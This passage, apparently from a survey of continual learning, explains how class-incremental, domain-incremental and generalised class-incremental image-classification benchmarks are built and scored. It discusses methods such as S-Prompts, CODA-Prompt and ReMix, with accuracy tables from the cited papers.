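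BiC's accuracy fell from 56.69% to 51.17% when Wu and colleagues set aside 40% of the stored images for validation instead of 10%.

### Learning without stored images

Without a buffer of stored images, a network cannot compare real images of old and new classes, and the problem is worse if it starts from random weights. Van de Ven and colleagues (2021) compared several methods that store no images and use no pretrained model.

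| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST, five tasks | CIFAR-10, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 19.92 | 18.74 |
| EWC | 19.95 | 18.63 |
| Generative replay, images | 91.30 | 17.21 |
| AR1 | 48.84 | 24.44 |
| SLDA | 87.30 | 38.35 |
| Generative classifier | 93.79 | 56.03 |
| Joint | 98.23 | 82.07 |

AR1 corrects the output weights and limits changes to the features. SLDA represents each class by its mean and a covariance shared by all classes; here it worked directly on the pixels. EWC cannot compare tasks. AR1 protects features learned from a first task of only two classes, which does little to make the network learn general features. Generative replay of images breaks down on photographs, as it did on Split CIFAR-100. Many methods that store no images rely on a pretrained model because it supplies useful features from the start.

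The generative classifier avoids comparing classes during training. Its model of each class, trained separately, estimates how probable an image is if it belongs to that class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

and the classifier chooses the class with the highest value. Adding a class leaves the estimates for other classes unchanged, so recency bias does not arise. The cost comes at test time, because the classifier must evaluate every class's model for each image. The reported score used 10,000 random samples per estimate, although a single sample still gave 50.86% on CIFAR-10.

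In their 2022 paper, van de Ven and colleagues suggest that learning to separate classes that never appear together may require either replay or this kind of comparison at test time. HAT with CSI offers some support for the second route. It stores no images and starts from random weights, yet it reached 87.8% on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, where DER++, a strong replay method, scored 66.0% with 200 stored images. CSI uses rotated copies of the current images as examples of unfamiliar input, so each task's model gets some practice at rejecting images before it ever meets another task. The final choice compares the outputs of all the tasks' models. (Kim and colleagues used a larger network than van de Ven and colleagues did, so their scores do not belong in the table above.)

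### Hard cases for the definition

#### One class per task

The definition allows tasks with a single class. Within-task prediction is then always correct, so class-incremental accuracy equals task-identification accuracy. Plain sequential training should score 1/T, which is also the chance level in this case.

Lesort and colleagues explain that weight regularisation fails here because a classifier needs at least two classes to learn what separates them, so a first task with one class leaves nothing useful to protect. The generative classifier avoids this problem because it trains on one class at a time, and its result does not depend on how the classes are grouped or ordered.

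#### Near-duplicate classes in different tasks

If one task contains "couch" and a later one contains "sofa", with the same kind of pictures under both names, the label sets are disjoint and the benchmark fits the definition. But no model can expect more than 50% on these two classes, even if it makes no mistakes within tasks. In a benchmark with 100 equally sized classes, the best possible score would be 99%. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no input belongs to two tasks. The product formula still holds for such images, but each task's detector would have to accept images that the other should also accept. Joint training would have the same ceiling, so the problem would show up in the upper reference.

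Pairs that are similar but distinguishable, such as oaks and maples, are more common. When they fall in different tasks, the network has at most a few stored images from which to learn the difference. Wu and colleagues believe such pairs help explain why large benchmarks are harder. They compared 100 and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each split into ten tasks with the same buffer size per class. With 1,000 classes, the gap to joint training grew from 31.1 to 45.2 points for iCaRL and from 10.5 to 16.0 for BiC. Using more classes puts more similar pairs in different tasks, but it also makes each task larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity.

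#### A class that is later subdivided

Suppose the first task includes "dog" and the fourth adds "poodle" and "beagle". A poodle now has two correct labels, even though all three class names are different. If the benchmark accepts only one label, a model that answers "poodle" for a poodle image from the first task's test set is marked wrong. A replay buffer makes this worse, because its stored dogs may include poodles labelled "dog", which contradict the new training data.

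This sequence does not meet the definition, even though its class names do not overlap. An image can belong to the first and fourth tasks at once, so the tasks are not mutually exclusive and the product formula is no longer justified. The designer could restore a single correct answer by redefining "dog" as "any other dog" and relabelling the old images. Another option is to score general and specific labels separately, but the model would then be predicting a hierarchy rather than choosing among classes.

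### The objection to disjoint classes

Outside benchmarks, classes rarely appear in one separate block and then disappear. A wildlife camera that records its first lynx, for example, will go on recording deer. Zhou and colleagues note that old classes often return in practice and that seeing them again makes learning easier. A benchmark whose tasks share no classes could therefore favour elaborate protections against forgetting, which returning classes would partly prevent in real data.

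Mittal and colleagues concede that strictly separated batches are unusual in practice, but defend them because they allow comparisons between methods and include the main difficulties. Van de Ven and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that the restricted setting reflects the real world poorly but is convenient for studying each scenario's difficulties in isolation. There was also a practical reason to use separated batches, since a benchmark with a freer stream needs a rule for when each class appears, and in 2021 van de Ven and colleagues described the principled design of such streams as a largely unaddressed question.

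Lesort and colleagues go further, arguing that a method which fails on disjoint classes may also fail on any part of a more complex problem that has the same structure. This is reasonable for classes that never appear together, such as products that a shop stops selling before their replacements arrive. It is less convincing where old classes keep returning, because each return lets the network contrast them with newer classes, which it cannot do in the disjoint sequence. EWC's failure on Split MNIST is good evidence that protecting weights does not teach a network to compare classes from different tasks, but it does not predict EWC's score on the wildlife camera.

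The formal results need less adjustment. Kim and colleagues consider a first dataset with dogs, cats and tigers and a second with dogs, computers and cars. They assign "dog" to the first task and treat the later dogs as more training data for it. This makes the label sets disjoint again, so the split into within-task prediction and task identification still applies to the finished model. But the training problem is different, because the network now trains on dogs alongside computers and cars.

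## Domain-incremental learning: the same labels, changing inputs

In a domain-incremental benchmark, every task contains the same classes, but their images look different each time. The training sets $D_1, \dots, D_T$ share one fixed label set Y, while the input distribution $P_t(x)$ changes with each task t. After each task, the model must provide a single function from X to Y, without being given the task number or needing to infer it.

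The labels stay the same across domains, but the number of images per label may vary. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025) compared methods that train separate prompts (small extra inputs to a pretrained model) for each domain with methods that share prompts between domains. Uneven class sizes within a domain harmed both types of method in a similar way, but the two types reacted differently when class proportions shifted between domains.

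Every label occurs in every task, so every output of the network keeps receiving examples. Plain sequential training therefore avoids the collapse seen in class-incremental learning, where old classes stop receiving examples and accuracy falls to about 1/T. The model can still forget the link between a label and how its examples looked in earlier tasks.

### Three constructions under one name

*Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the setting as a series of new domains with the same categories, and tests its method on four datasets, including CORe50 and DomainNet. Such datasets differ in the kinds of images that share a label.

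#### The same objects under new conditions

In the new-instances sequence of CORe50, each of the eight tasks is one recording session with a new background and new lighting. In each session, a person holds and turns each of the 50 objects in front of the camera for a 15-second video, which gives about 300 frames per object and 15,000 images per task. With 50 object labels, chance accuracy is 2%.

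Lomonaco and Maltoni found that plain sequential training gave only slightly lower accuracy than training on all the sessions so far, provided that they chose the learning rate carefully and stopped training early. Each session trains the model on every object again, which reduces forgetting. When they split the same dataset by class instead, plain sequential training made the model forget the earlier classes completely.

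A cup keeps its handle and printed pattern in every session, but the table behind it changes, so a model can keep relying on the first two but not on the table. The benchmark therefore tests whether learned features stay valid when the surroundings change. All the test images come from three further sessions that the model never trains on, so the benchmark does not directly test memory of any one session. A model could forget whatever was specific to session 1 without any change in its score.

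Rotated MNIST is also domain-incremental, and Semola and colleagues list it next to CORe50's new-instances sequence. Rotation changes every stroke of the image, not only its background. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment, plain sequential training performs far worse than joint training.

#### The same classes in new styles

DomainNet contains roughly 600,000 images of 345 classes in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick line drawings, photographs and sketches. As a continual-learning benchmark it has six tasks, one per style, each with all 345 classes, so chance accuracy is 0.3%. A photograph of a dog shows fur and colour, while a quick drawing has only a few strokes, so the model has to adapt its features to each new style and still recognise images in the old ones.

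Some styles are harder than others. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives separate accuracies for each. SOYO, a recent method that stores no images, reached 87.41% on photographs, 72.29% on quick drawings and 46.76% on infographics. The paper's own method scored 69.79% on quick drawings and a reduced version that used only prompts scored 64.12%, but both scored about 87% on photographs. Perhaps the pretrained model already handled photographs well and needed further training mainly for the images that look least like photographs.

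These differences also make a falling accuracy curve harder to interpret. If infographics arrive late in the sequence, average accuracy drops at that point, even if the model has forgotten nothing.

#### New subclasses under old labels

A designer can also keep the labels and change the kinds of object they cover. CIFAR-100 suits this because it has 20 superclasses of five subclasses each.

1. Use the 20 superclasses as the labels.
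2. Put the five subclasses of each superclass in some order.
3. Build task 1 from the first subclass of every superclass, task 2 from the second, and so on.

This gives five tasks of 20 subclasses, each with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The model chooses among 20 labels throughout, so chance level is 5%. In alphabetical order, five of the 20 labels look like this:

| Label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
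|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | maple | oak | palm | pine | willow |
| Fish | aquarium fish | flatfish | ray | shark | trout |
| Household electrical devices | clock | keyboard | lamp | telephone | television |
| Vehicles 1 | bicycle | bus | motorcycle | pickup truck | train |
| Vehicles 2 | lawn mower | rocket | streetcar | tank | tractor |

The style of the pictures stays the same, but the subclasses under each label change, so the benchmark tests whether the model's decision rule generalises to new subclasses. A rule learned from maples probably covers oaks but may fail on palms. Training on clocks doesn't help a model recognise keyboards, even though the two share a label. The two vehicle labels are harder still, because a model that has learned to label a bus "vehicles 1" is likely to label a streetcar the same way, when the correct label is "vehicles 2".

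The order of subclasses therefore matters. There are $(5!)^{20}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{41}$, possible sequences, and a paper that reports only "CIFAR-100 superclasses, five tasks" does not specify which one it used. The same images with their 100 original labels would make a class-incremental benchmark.

CDDB, a widely used deepfake benchmark, is closer to this construction than to DomainNet, although papers call its parts domains. The model classifies inputs as real or fake in every task, and the fakes in each task come from a different source.

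### Why a good score can hide forgetting

Suppose a model keeps nothing from earlier tasks except what its training on the latest task happens to supply. With T equal tasks, its average accuracy is

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\,a_{\text{last}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)a_{\text{other}}$$

where $a_{\text{last}}$ is its accuracy on the latest task and $a_{\text{other}}$ its accuracy on the rest. In class-incremental learning $a_{\text{other}}$ is about zero, because the model never gives an old label. In domain-incremental learning every label is still in use, so even blind guessing on the old tasks earns the chance level.

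On domain-incremental Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, plain sequential training scores about what a model would get if it had forgotten the earlier tasks entirely. Split MNIST has five tasks with two labels each, so a model with 99% accuracy on the last task and chance accuracy (50%) on the others would average 59.8%. Plain sequential training scored 60.13%. Split CIFAR-100 has ten labels per task, so 77% on the last task and 10% on the others would average 16.7%, and the measured score was 18.42%. By the same arithmetic, EWC's 63.03% on Split MNIST implies about 54% on the four earlier tasks, barely above chance.

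$a_{\text{other}}$ can be far above chance when the tasks resemble each other. Wang, Huang and Hong (2022), in *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers*, froze a pretrained model and trained a separate set of prompts for each of five CDDB domains. They did this with an image-only model and with CLIP, which handles both images and text. The table shows the CLIP version's accuracy on every domain after each stage, with the mean added.

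| Accuracy (%) after training on | GauGAN | BigGAN | WildDeepfake | WhichFaceReal | SAN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauGAN | 99.85 | 87.75 | 49.15 | 50.50 | 50.00 | 67.45 |
| + BigGAN | 99.90 | 98.88 | 51.24 | 52.50 | 50.00 | 70.50 |
| + WildDeepfake | 99.90 | 98.75 | 82.16 | 52.25 | 51.11 | 76.83 |
| + WhichFaceReal | 99.85 | 98.50 | 82.06 | 96.25 | 52.22 | 85.78 |
| + SAN | 99.30 | 96.75 | 82.06 | 96.25 | 68.89 | 88.65 |

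After training on one of the five domains, the model averaged 67.45% accuracy across all five. It recognised 87.75% of the BigGAN images before training on any of them, and was at chance on the other three domains. These results on domains not yet trained on, the entries above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, measure how well a skill transfers to later domains. The same entries mean little in class-incremental learning, because a model cannot predict classes it has not been trained on.

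The image-only version scored 62.08% after the first domain alone and 74.51% after all five. LwF scored 60.94% after all five and EWC scored 50.59%, both lower than the image-only version's score after one domain.

A further reference score would separate what a learner remembers from what it gets right because the tasks resemble each other. The researcher trains a fresh model on the last task only and tests it on all of them. If that model scores 45% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and a continual learner scores 48%, only the three-point difference can count as evidence that the learner has retained anything from earlier tasks.

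### Methods that suit one scenario and fail in the other

Park, Lee and Park, in *Versatile Incremental Learning*, ran the same methods on the same datasets in both scenarios, though their main interest was a stream that mixes new classes with new domains. They split DomainNet into five tasks of 69 classes for the class-incremental version and six tasks of all 345 classes for the domain-incremental version. CODA-Prompt and LAE are class-incremental methods that start from a pretrained model, and S-Prompts is the method of Wang and colleagues.

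| Accuracy (%) | CORe50, new classes | CORe50, new domains | DomainNet, new classes | DomainNet, new domains | Forgetting, DomainNet, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 21.54 | 23.52 | 35.43 | 39.52 | 28.81 |
| EWC | 33.89 | 73.86 | 53.04 | 41.58 | 26.79 |
| LAE | 77.11 | 83.09 | 65.06 | 44.67 | 28.99 |
| CODA-Prompt | 77.85 | 84.36 | 65.21 | 49.13 | 25.96 |
| S-Prompts | 68.27 | 86.50 | 39.78 | 50.80 | 4.20 |

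On DomainNet, CODA-Prompt beat S-Prompts by 25 points when the tasks added new classes but trailed it by almost two when they added new styles. LAE fell from 65.06% with new classes to 44.67% with new styles. Park and colleagues attribute this to the output layer. A class-incremental method has one set of output weights for "dog", and training on dog sketches overwrites the weights learned from dog photographs. S-Prompts avoids this by giving each domain its own prompts and output weights, but it must then choose the right set for each test image, and when the tasks add new classes, a wrong choice produces a wrong answer.

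This reversal does not always occur. On iDigits, which contains the ten digits from four domains, CODA-Prompt beat S-Prompts in both scenarios, by 69.97% to 55.09% with new classes and by 77.42% to 75.11% with new domains.

CODA-Prompt and S-Prompts had final accuracies within two points of each other on DomainNet, but the last column shows that CODA-Prompt lost 26 points on earlier domains and S-Prompts only four. CODA-Prompt must therefore have learned the individual styles much better than S-Prompts and then forgotten much of what it learned. Someone who can retrain the model occasionally might still prefer CODA-Prompt, but someone who cannot would prefer S-Prompts.

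Low forgetting is not a good result when accuracy is also low. On CORe50's new domains, plain sequential training forgot only 3.09 points but finished at 23.52% accuracy, so it can never have been accurate. Lomonaco and Maltoni had found sequential training nearly as good as training on all the data, but with a different network and careful tuning. Sequential training is the lower reference on this benchmark, and its accuracy evidently depends on how much effort goes into it.

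*Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (2026) reports higher scores, 92.36% on CORe50 and 71.12% on DomainNet, without stored images.

### Does it help to infer the domain first?

The model does not have to identify the domain, but it may try. If it can tell that an image is a sketch, it can use parameters trained only on sketches, which later training never touches. Whether this is a good strategy depends on what a wrong guess costs. Summing over the domains k gives

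$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

In class-incremental learning, only one term of the sum is nonzero for a given class, because each class belongs to one task. In domain-incremental learning, every term can contribute to the right answer. Suppose a model labels 95% of images correctly when it knows the task, but identifies the task for only half of them. It scores about 47.5% in class-incremental learning. In domain-incremental learning, if the parameters for a wrong domain still give the right label 70% of the time, it scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5%.

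During training, S-Prompts groups the pretrained model's features for each domain into five clusters and stores their centres. At test time, it identifies the domain by finding the centre nearest to the image, then uses the prompts for that centre's domain. This adds about 2.5 milliseconds to the 9.4 that the pretrained model needs per image.

On CDDB this procedure found the right domain about 80% of the time. Accuracy was 88.65%, compared with 92.72% when the researchers supplied the domain and 80.12% when the model picked one at random. If the random choice was uniform, it was right one time in five, so the sum above implies that the model classified about 77% of images correctly with the wrong domain's prompts. Identifying the domain 80% of the time should then give 0.8 × 92.72 + 0.2 × 77, or 89.6%, close to the measured 88.65%.

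Misidentifying the domain lowers accuracy more in some domains than in others. The procedure recognised GauGAN images only 74% of the time, but accuracy on them was still 99.30%. It recognised SAN images 66% of the time, and accuracy on them was 68.89%, compared with 85.56% when the model was given the domain. SAN accounts for more than four fifths of the accuracy gap between inferring the domain and being given it. When Wang and colleagues averaged over all test images instead of over domains, the gap shrank from four points to one.

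The strategy suits anyone who cannot store old images. It also let S-Prompts beat joint training on DomainNet, by 67.78% to 64.08%. Wang and colleagues suggest that one set of prompts cannot handle such different styles at once. They also report that the strategy performs poorly in class-incremental learning, which is more sensitive to mistakes in identifying the task.

In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that inferring the domain can be difficult and is not necessarily the most effective solution. Using separate parameters for each domain also forgoes transfer between domains. CORe50 provides some support for these doubts. Its test images come from sessions outside the training sequence, so none of the training domains is the correct one, and the method can only choose the most similar session. S-Prompts scored 89.06%, about four points below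 joint training, although it still beat every other method that Wang and colleagues tested on CORe50. *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* argues that prompt methods tend to fit the artistic style of a domain and treat background texture as a feature of the class.

Researchers have mostly responded by improving the domain prediction. According to *Time to Fake It* (2026), a study of fairness in deepfake detection, the S-Prompts successors PINA and SOYO use dedicated components for this. Predicting the domain makes most sense when domains are easy to tell apart and need different treatment, as in DomainNet. The domains in CORe50 differ only in background, so a single model that ignores the background should not need to predict the domain.

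### When a label has no common look, or changes its meaning

#### Odd and even digits

In the domain-incremental Split MNIST of *Three scenarios for continual learning*, the two labels mean "even" and "odd". The model has to memorise which digits are even, because 0, 2 and 4 have no shape in common that marks them as even. Learning 2 and 3 first can mislead it about 8, which looks more like a 3 than a 2.

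The sequence fits the definition of domain-incremental learning, but it tests something different from Permuted MNIST, where each label always stands for the same digit. In one paper that ran both under this scenario, EWC closed 83% of the gap between plain sequential and joint training on Permuted MNIST, but only 12% on the odd/even version. Generative replay closed 87% on Permuted MNIST and 93% on the odd/even version. Protecting important weights seems to work when each label keeps the same members, and to fail when a label has to include new members that share nothing with the old ones.

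Arbitrary labels can also make a benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to learning in sequence. On Split CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues (2022) assigned ten randomly chosen classes to each of ten labels. Joint training reached 46.85% accuracy, compared with 49.78% when all 100 classes had separate labels, even though random guessing would be right ten times as often with ten labels. They concede that datasets split by class are less intuitive and realistic when used this way.

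#### A six that becomes a nine

*CL3*, a paper on lifelong learning, uses angles between 0 and 180 degrees for Rotated MNIST. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If one task shows upright digits and another shows them upside down, the same image can require the answer "6" in one task and "9" in the other, and no function from images to labels can give both answers.

With two such tasks, if a rotated 6 looked exactly like a 9, a model could get only half of the 6s and 9s right, which would limit its accuracy to about 90%. Joint training would have the same limit, as it does with near-duplicate classes. Telling the model the angle would remove the limit but make the benchmark task-incremental. With smaller angles, the labels keep their meaning.

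#### Domains that share no labels

Derakhshani, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2022), in *LifeLonger*, built a sequence from four collections of medical images of blood cells, abdominal organs and two kinds of tissue. They call each collection a domain and the scenario "cross-domain incremental learning". The collections have 8, 11, 9 and 8 classes, and no class carries over from one to the next. If the model has to name the class, the version without domain information is class-incremental with four tasks, and the version with it is task-incremental.

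| Accuracy (%) | Domain given | Domain not given |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 28.61 | 21.59 |
| LwF | 40.95 | 37.95 |
| iCaRL | 51.22 | 50.78 |
| Joint training | 93.28 | 93.28 |

For iCaRL, knowing the collection made almost no difference, perhaps because a scan of an organ and a microscope image of a blood cell are so easy to tell apart. All three methods fell more than 40 points short of joint training even with the domain given. Derakhshani and colleagues had in mind a hospital that receives new kinds of examination over time, and the sequence is sensible for that purpose. Its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would recognise the same diseases in images from a new scanner, which is the case the word "domain" suggests.

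## Generalised class-incremental learning: returning classes in unequal amounts

Class-incremental benchmarks never repeat a class, while domain-incremental benchmarks include every class in every task. Most real data streams fall between the two. For example, the wildlife camera that kept recording deer after its first lynx might also record foxes in most weeks and badgers in a few, with twenty animals one week and two hundred the next.

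Mi, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Class Incremental Learning*, proposed a framework for building such streams out of ordinary labelled datasets. It drops three assumptions of the usual class-incremental split:

- every task contains the same number of classes;
- a class never returns once its task has ended;
- every class has the same number of training examples.

The test is the same as in class-incremental learning.

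### Drawing tasks at random

Instead of cutting a shuffled list of classes into groups, the designer draws each task from probability distributions. Kanagarajah, Ambegoda and Rodrigo (2023), in *SATHUR*, restate the procedure for task t as

$$K_t \sim \mathcal{D}(t), \qquad S_t \sim \mathcal{R}(W_t^1, K_t), \qquad C_t \sim \mathcal{M}(W_t^2, S_t)$$

1. Draw $K_t$, the number of classes in the task.
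2. Draw $S_t$, the classes that appear. Each class has an appearance weight in $W_t^1$, and a larger weight makes it likelier to appear.
3. Draw $C_t$, the number of examples of each chosen class, using the size weights in $W_t^2$.

The distributions and weights can change from task to task, so the ordinary split is a special case. To get Split CIFAR-100, the designer fixes $K_t$ at ten, gives zero appearance weight to every class already used, and makes the size weights equal.

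For CIFAR-100, Kanagarajah and colleagues follow the set-up of Mi and colleagues, with 20 tasks of 1,000 images. They draw the number of classes in each task uniformly from 1 to 100 and give all classes the same appearance weight. Three versions differ in their size weights, which are all equal in the uniform version. In the task-varied version, random noise changes them slightly in each task. In the long-tailed version, they fall exponentially from one class to the next, so that the largest is five times the smallest, and the same classes stay rare throughout.

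These settings make the stream less class-incremental than its name suggests. Each class has a 50.5% chance of appearing in any given task, so on average the model has seen 76 classes after two tasks, 88 after three and 97 after five. The other fifteen tasks contain almost only returning classes. Absences are also short, with only a 3% chance that a class misses five tasks in a row. A designer who wants longer absences could draw the number of classes per task from 1 to 20 instead. A class would then appear in about one task in ten, but about 11 of the 100 classes would never appear.

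Even with equal size weights, the number of images a class gets depends on how many classes share its task. It gets about 500 if there is one other class and about ten if there are 99 others. A task with a single class would need 1,000 images of that class, twice what CIFAR-100 provides per class for training, so an implementation also needs a rule for such draws.

### Three tasks by hand

Take ten classes, A to J, with 100 examples per task. The appearance weights are equal, and the size weights are a rounded version of the long-tailed setting. Suppose that the first step gives four, five and three classes for the three tasks, and that the second step picks the classes shown below. Each class then receives a share of the 100 examples in proportion to its size weight. In task 1 the classes A, C, H and I have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, so A receives half the examples. (A real draw would scatter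 around these numbers.)

| Class | Size weight | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| B | 4 | – | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 3 | 30 | – | 30 | 60 |
| D | 3 | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| E | 2 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| F | 2 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| G | 2 | – | – | – | 0 |
| H | 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 20 |
| I | 1 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| J | 1 | – | 10 | – | 10 |

The test after task 3 uses equal numbers of images from each of the nine classes seen so far. It excludes G, which has not yet appeared. With these task sizes, any given class had a 21% chance of being left out of all three tasks. Classes I and B count equally in the score, although the model has seen eight times as many examples of B.

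Using a replay buffer also requires choosing which images to keep. A random sample of 27 images from the stream will contain about seven of B and one of I, while a buffer of the same size that reserves equal space for each class will hold three of each.

### Why one score cannot show what failed

The stream in the table tests at least four abilities. Class A tests retention, because the model trained on 50 examples and then received no more for two tasks. Class C tests integration, because it returns in task 3 and the model has to use the new images to improve on what it learned about C earlier. Class J tests learning from few examples. Task 2 tests how well the model handles imbalance, since B outnumbers J by four to one and a model that favours B will make fewer training errors.

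Suppose one learner forgets every class missing from the latest task. It scores 90% on B, C and D, and 30% on the other six classes. A second learner retains old classes very well but learns poorly from small numbers of examples. It scores 90% on A, B and C, which have at least 50 examples each, and 30% on the rest. Both learners average 50%. Listing the accuracy of each class helps only a little, because the two learners differ on just two of the nine classes, A and D. In a random stream, forgetting and poor learning from few examples are hard to tell apart, since a class that has appeared often has usually also appeared recently.

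To test the abilities separately, a researcher needs streams in which only one of these things varies. Several existing designs can serve this purpose because they relax some of the three assumptions and keep others.

### Blurry task boundaries

*Rainbow Memory* (2021) defines a stream called Blurry M, in which each task has its own major classes that supply (100 − M)% of its images, and the remaining minor classes supply the other M%. With CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks and M = 10, each of a task's ten major classes would supply 450 images, and each of the 90 minor classes five or six. All 100 classes are present from the first task onwards, so the list of possible answers stops growing while the model keeps getting more data on each class, and accuracy rises along the sequence instead of falling. With M = 30, accuracy stays roughly flat.

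The i-Blurry design keeps some classes out of the mixing. N% of the classes are disjoint, meaning that each appears in only one task, and the rest are blurry. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) uses N = 50 and M = 10 on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. If M is the number of images that a blurry class supplies to each task outside its main one, every task has the following make-up:

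- five disjoint classes with 500 images each;
- five blurry classes in their main task, with 410 images each;
- 45 other blurry classes with ten images each.

Each task therefore has 5,000 images and 55 classes. All of the classes in the first task are new to the model, and each later task has five new ones.

Si-Blurry makes this arrangement random. As *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) describes it, the designer randomly splits the classes into disjoint and blurry ones, then randomly divides each group among the tasks, so that tasks differ in their number of classes. The designer then shuffles a fixed proportion of the blurry classes' images across all the tasks. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) keeps the original settings, with half the classes disjoint and 10% of the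 blurry images shuffled. On CIFAR-100, this shuffles 2,500 of the 50,000 images.

*GACL* (2024), which introduces a method for such streams, finds that only Si-Blurry, of the three designs, drops all three assumptions. It defines Blurry M as a stream in which some classes are disjoint and the rest appear in every task. *Rainbow Memory* defines it differently, so the meaning of the name depends on the paper. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) shows formally that Si-Blurry fits the framework of Mi and colleagues, with the extra condition that the model sees each image only once.

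Shuffling moves images between tasks but removes none, so on a balanced dataset every class has the same total number of images by the end of the Si-Blurry stream. The imbalance exists only within tasks. In the long-tailed version of Mi and colleagues' stream, by contrast, some classes are rare throughout.

### Repetition and long tails on their own

In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) study returning classes without most of the other complications. They built two stream generators.

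The slot-based generator gives every task K slots, fills each slot with images of one class, and uses every image in the dataset exactly once. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, K = 10 gives the ordinary class-incremental split and K = 100 puts every class in every task. With K = 20 there are 200 slots of 250 images, two for each class. Changing K therefore varies the stream from no repetition to full repetition while keeping the total amount of data per class the same.

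The sampling-based generator can make streams of any length. The designer chooses how the first appearances of classes spread over the stream and how likely each class is to return in any later task. The number of classes in a task follows from these probabilities, whereas Mi and colleagues draw it first. Within a task, every class present gets the same number of images, and the same image may return.

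Long-tailed class-incremental learning keeps classes unequal in size but does not repeat them across tasks. In *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues cut down the training images so that the number per class falls exponentially, then split the classes into disjoint tasks. The ordered version starts with the most common classes and ends with the rarest, while the shuffled version mixes common and rare classes in each task. Their main experiments set the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the rarest class divided by that of the most common, to 0.01. On CIFAR-100, this means five images in the rarest class and 500 in the most common.

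*Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) uses a simpler version with only two class sizes. Each of its ten tasks mixes common and rare classes. On CIFAR-100, 30 classes keep all 500 images and 70 have only five, so 70% of the classes have about 2% of the images. The paper inverts the imbalance ratio, dividing the larger class size by the smaller, so the same contrast of five images against 500 gives a ratio of 100.

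| Stream | Classes per task | Do classes return? | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, equal tasks | Fixed | No | Equal |
| Blurry M (*Rainbow Memory*) | Fixed | Yes, all of them | Unequal in each task, equal overall |
| i-Blurry | Fixed | Blurry classes only | Unequal in each task, equal overall |
| Si-Blurry | Random | Blurry classes only | Unequal in each task, equal overall |
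| Repetition, slot-based | Fixed number of slots | Yes, if there are enough slots | Equal overall |
| Repetition, sampling-based | Random | Yes, with a set probability | Equal in each task, can be unequal overall |
| Long-tailed class-incremental | Fixed | No | Unequal overall |
| Mi and colleagues, long-tailed | Random | Yes | Unequal in each task and overall |

### Separating the abilities

These streams allow controlled comparisons in which a gap between two scores has fewer possible causes.

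| Comparison | What a gap points to |
|---|---|
| Joint training on balanced and on long-tailed images, with the same total number | Too few examples of some classes, or imbalance, with no effect of sequence |
| Slot-based streams with few and with many slots | Retention, because the data for each class stay the same |
| Uniform and long-tailed size weights in sequence, less the same gap in joint training | Coping with imbalance while learning in stages |
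| Accuracy on a class just before and just after it returns | Integration |

The first comparison needs a balanced control with the same total number of images. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that the accuracy of joint training on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.64% on the full dataset to 36.94% on the long-tailed one. But if the most common class keeps all 500 of its images, the long-tailed dataset has only about 10,900 images instead of 50,000. Some of the loss would have occurred even with 109 images in every class, and a balanced control of that size would show how much. The effects of scarcity and imbalance also need separating. If every class had five images, for example, the data would be scarce but balanced.

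The long-tailed streams also changed the ranking of methods. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two methods that use stored images and distillation. Both started with 50 classes and then learned five at a time. LUCIR here classifies an image by the nearest class average.

| Average incremental accuracy (%) | Balanced | Long-tailed, ordered | Long-tailed, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
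| PODNet | 61.16 | 43.96 | 34.84 |
| LUCIR | 59.29 | 44.40 | 37.88 |

PODNet was ahead on balanced data, but LUCIR was ahead on both long-tailed streams, by a clear margin on the shuffled one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PODNet stayed ahead in all three settings. The higher scores on the ordered stream need some caution, because its first task contains the 50 most common classes, and average incremental accuracy includes the score on that easy first task.

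Liu, Hu and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for imbalance. After the usual training on each task, they froze the feature extractor and adjusted the output layer on batches in which every class was equally likely. On the shuffled stream with five tasks, this raised the accuracy of another version of LUCIR from 35.09% to 39.40%. The output layer's bias towards common classes therefore caused part of the loss, but after correcting it, accuracy stayed well below that on balanced data.

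### Results on generalised streams

Mi and colleagues introduced their own method, ReMix, along with the framework. It combines replay with Mixup, which blends the labels of two images in the same proportion as the images:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a rare class has ten images, pairing them with images of common classes produces many different examples that still contain something of the rare class. Mi and colleagues report that ReMix beat the best existing methods on CIFAR-100 by significant margins.

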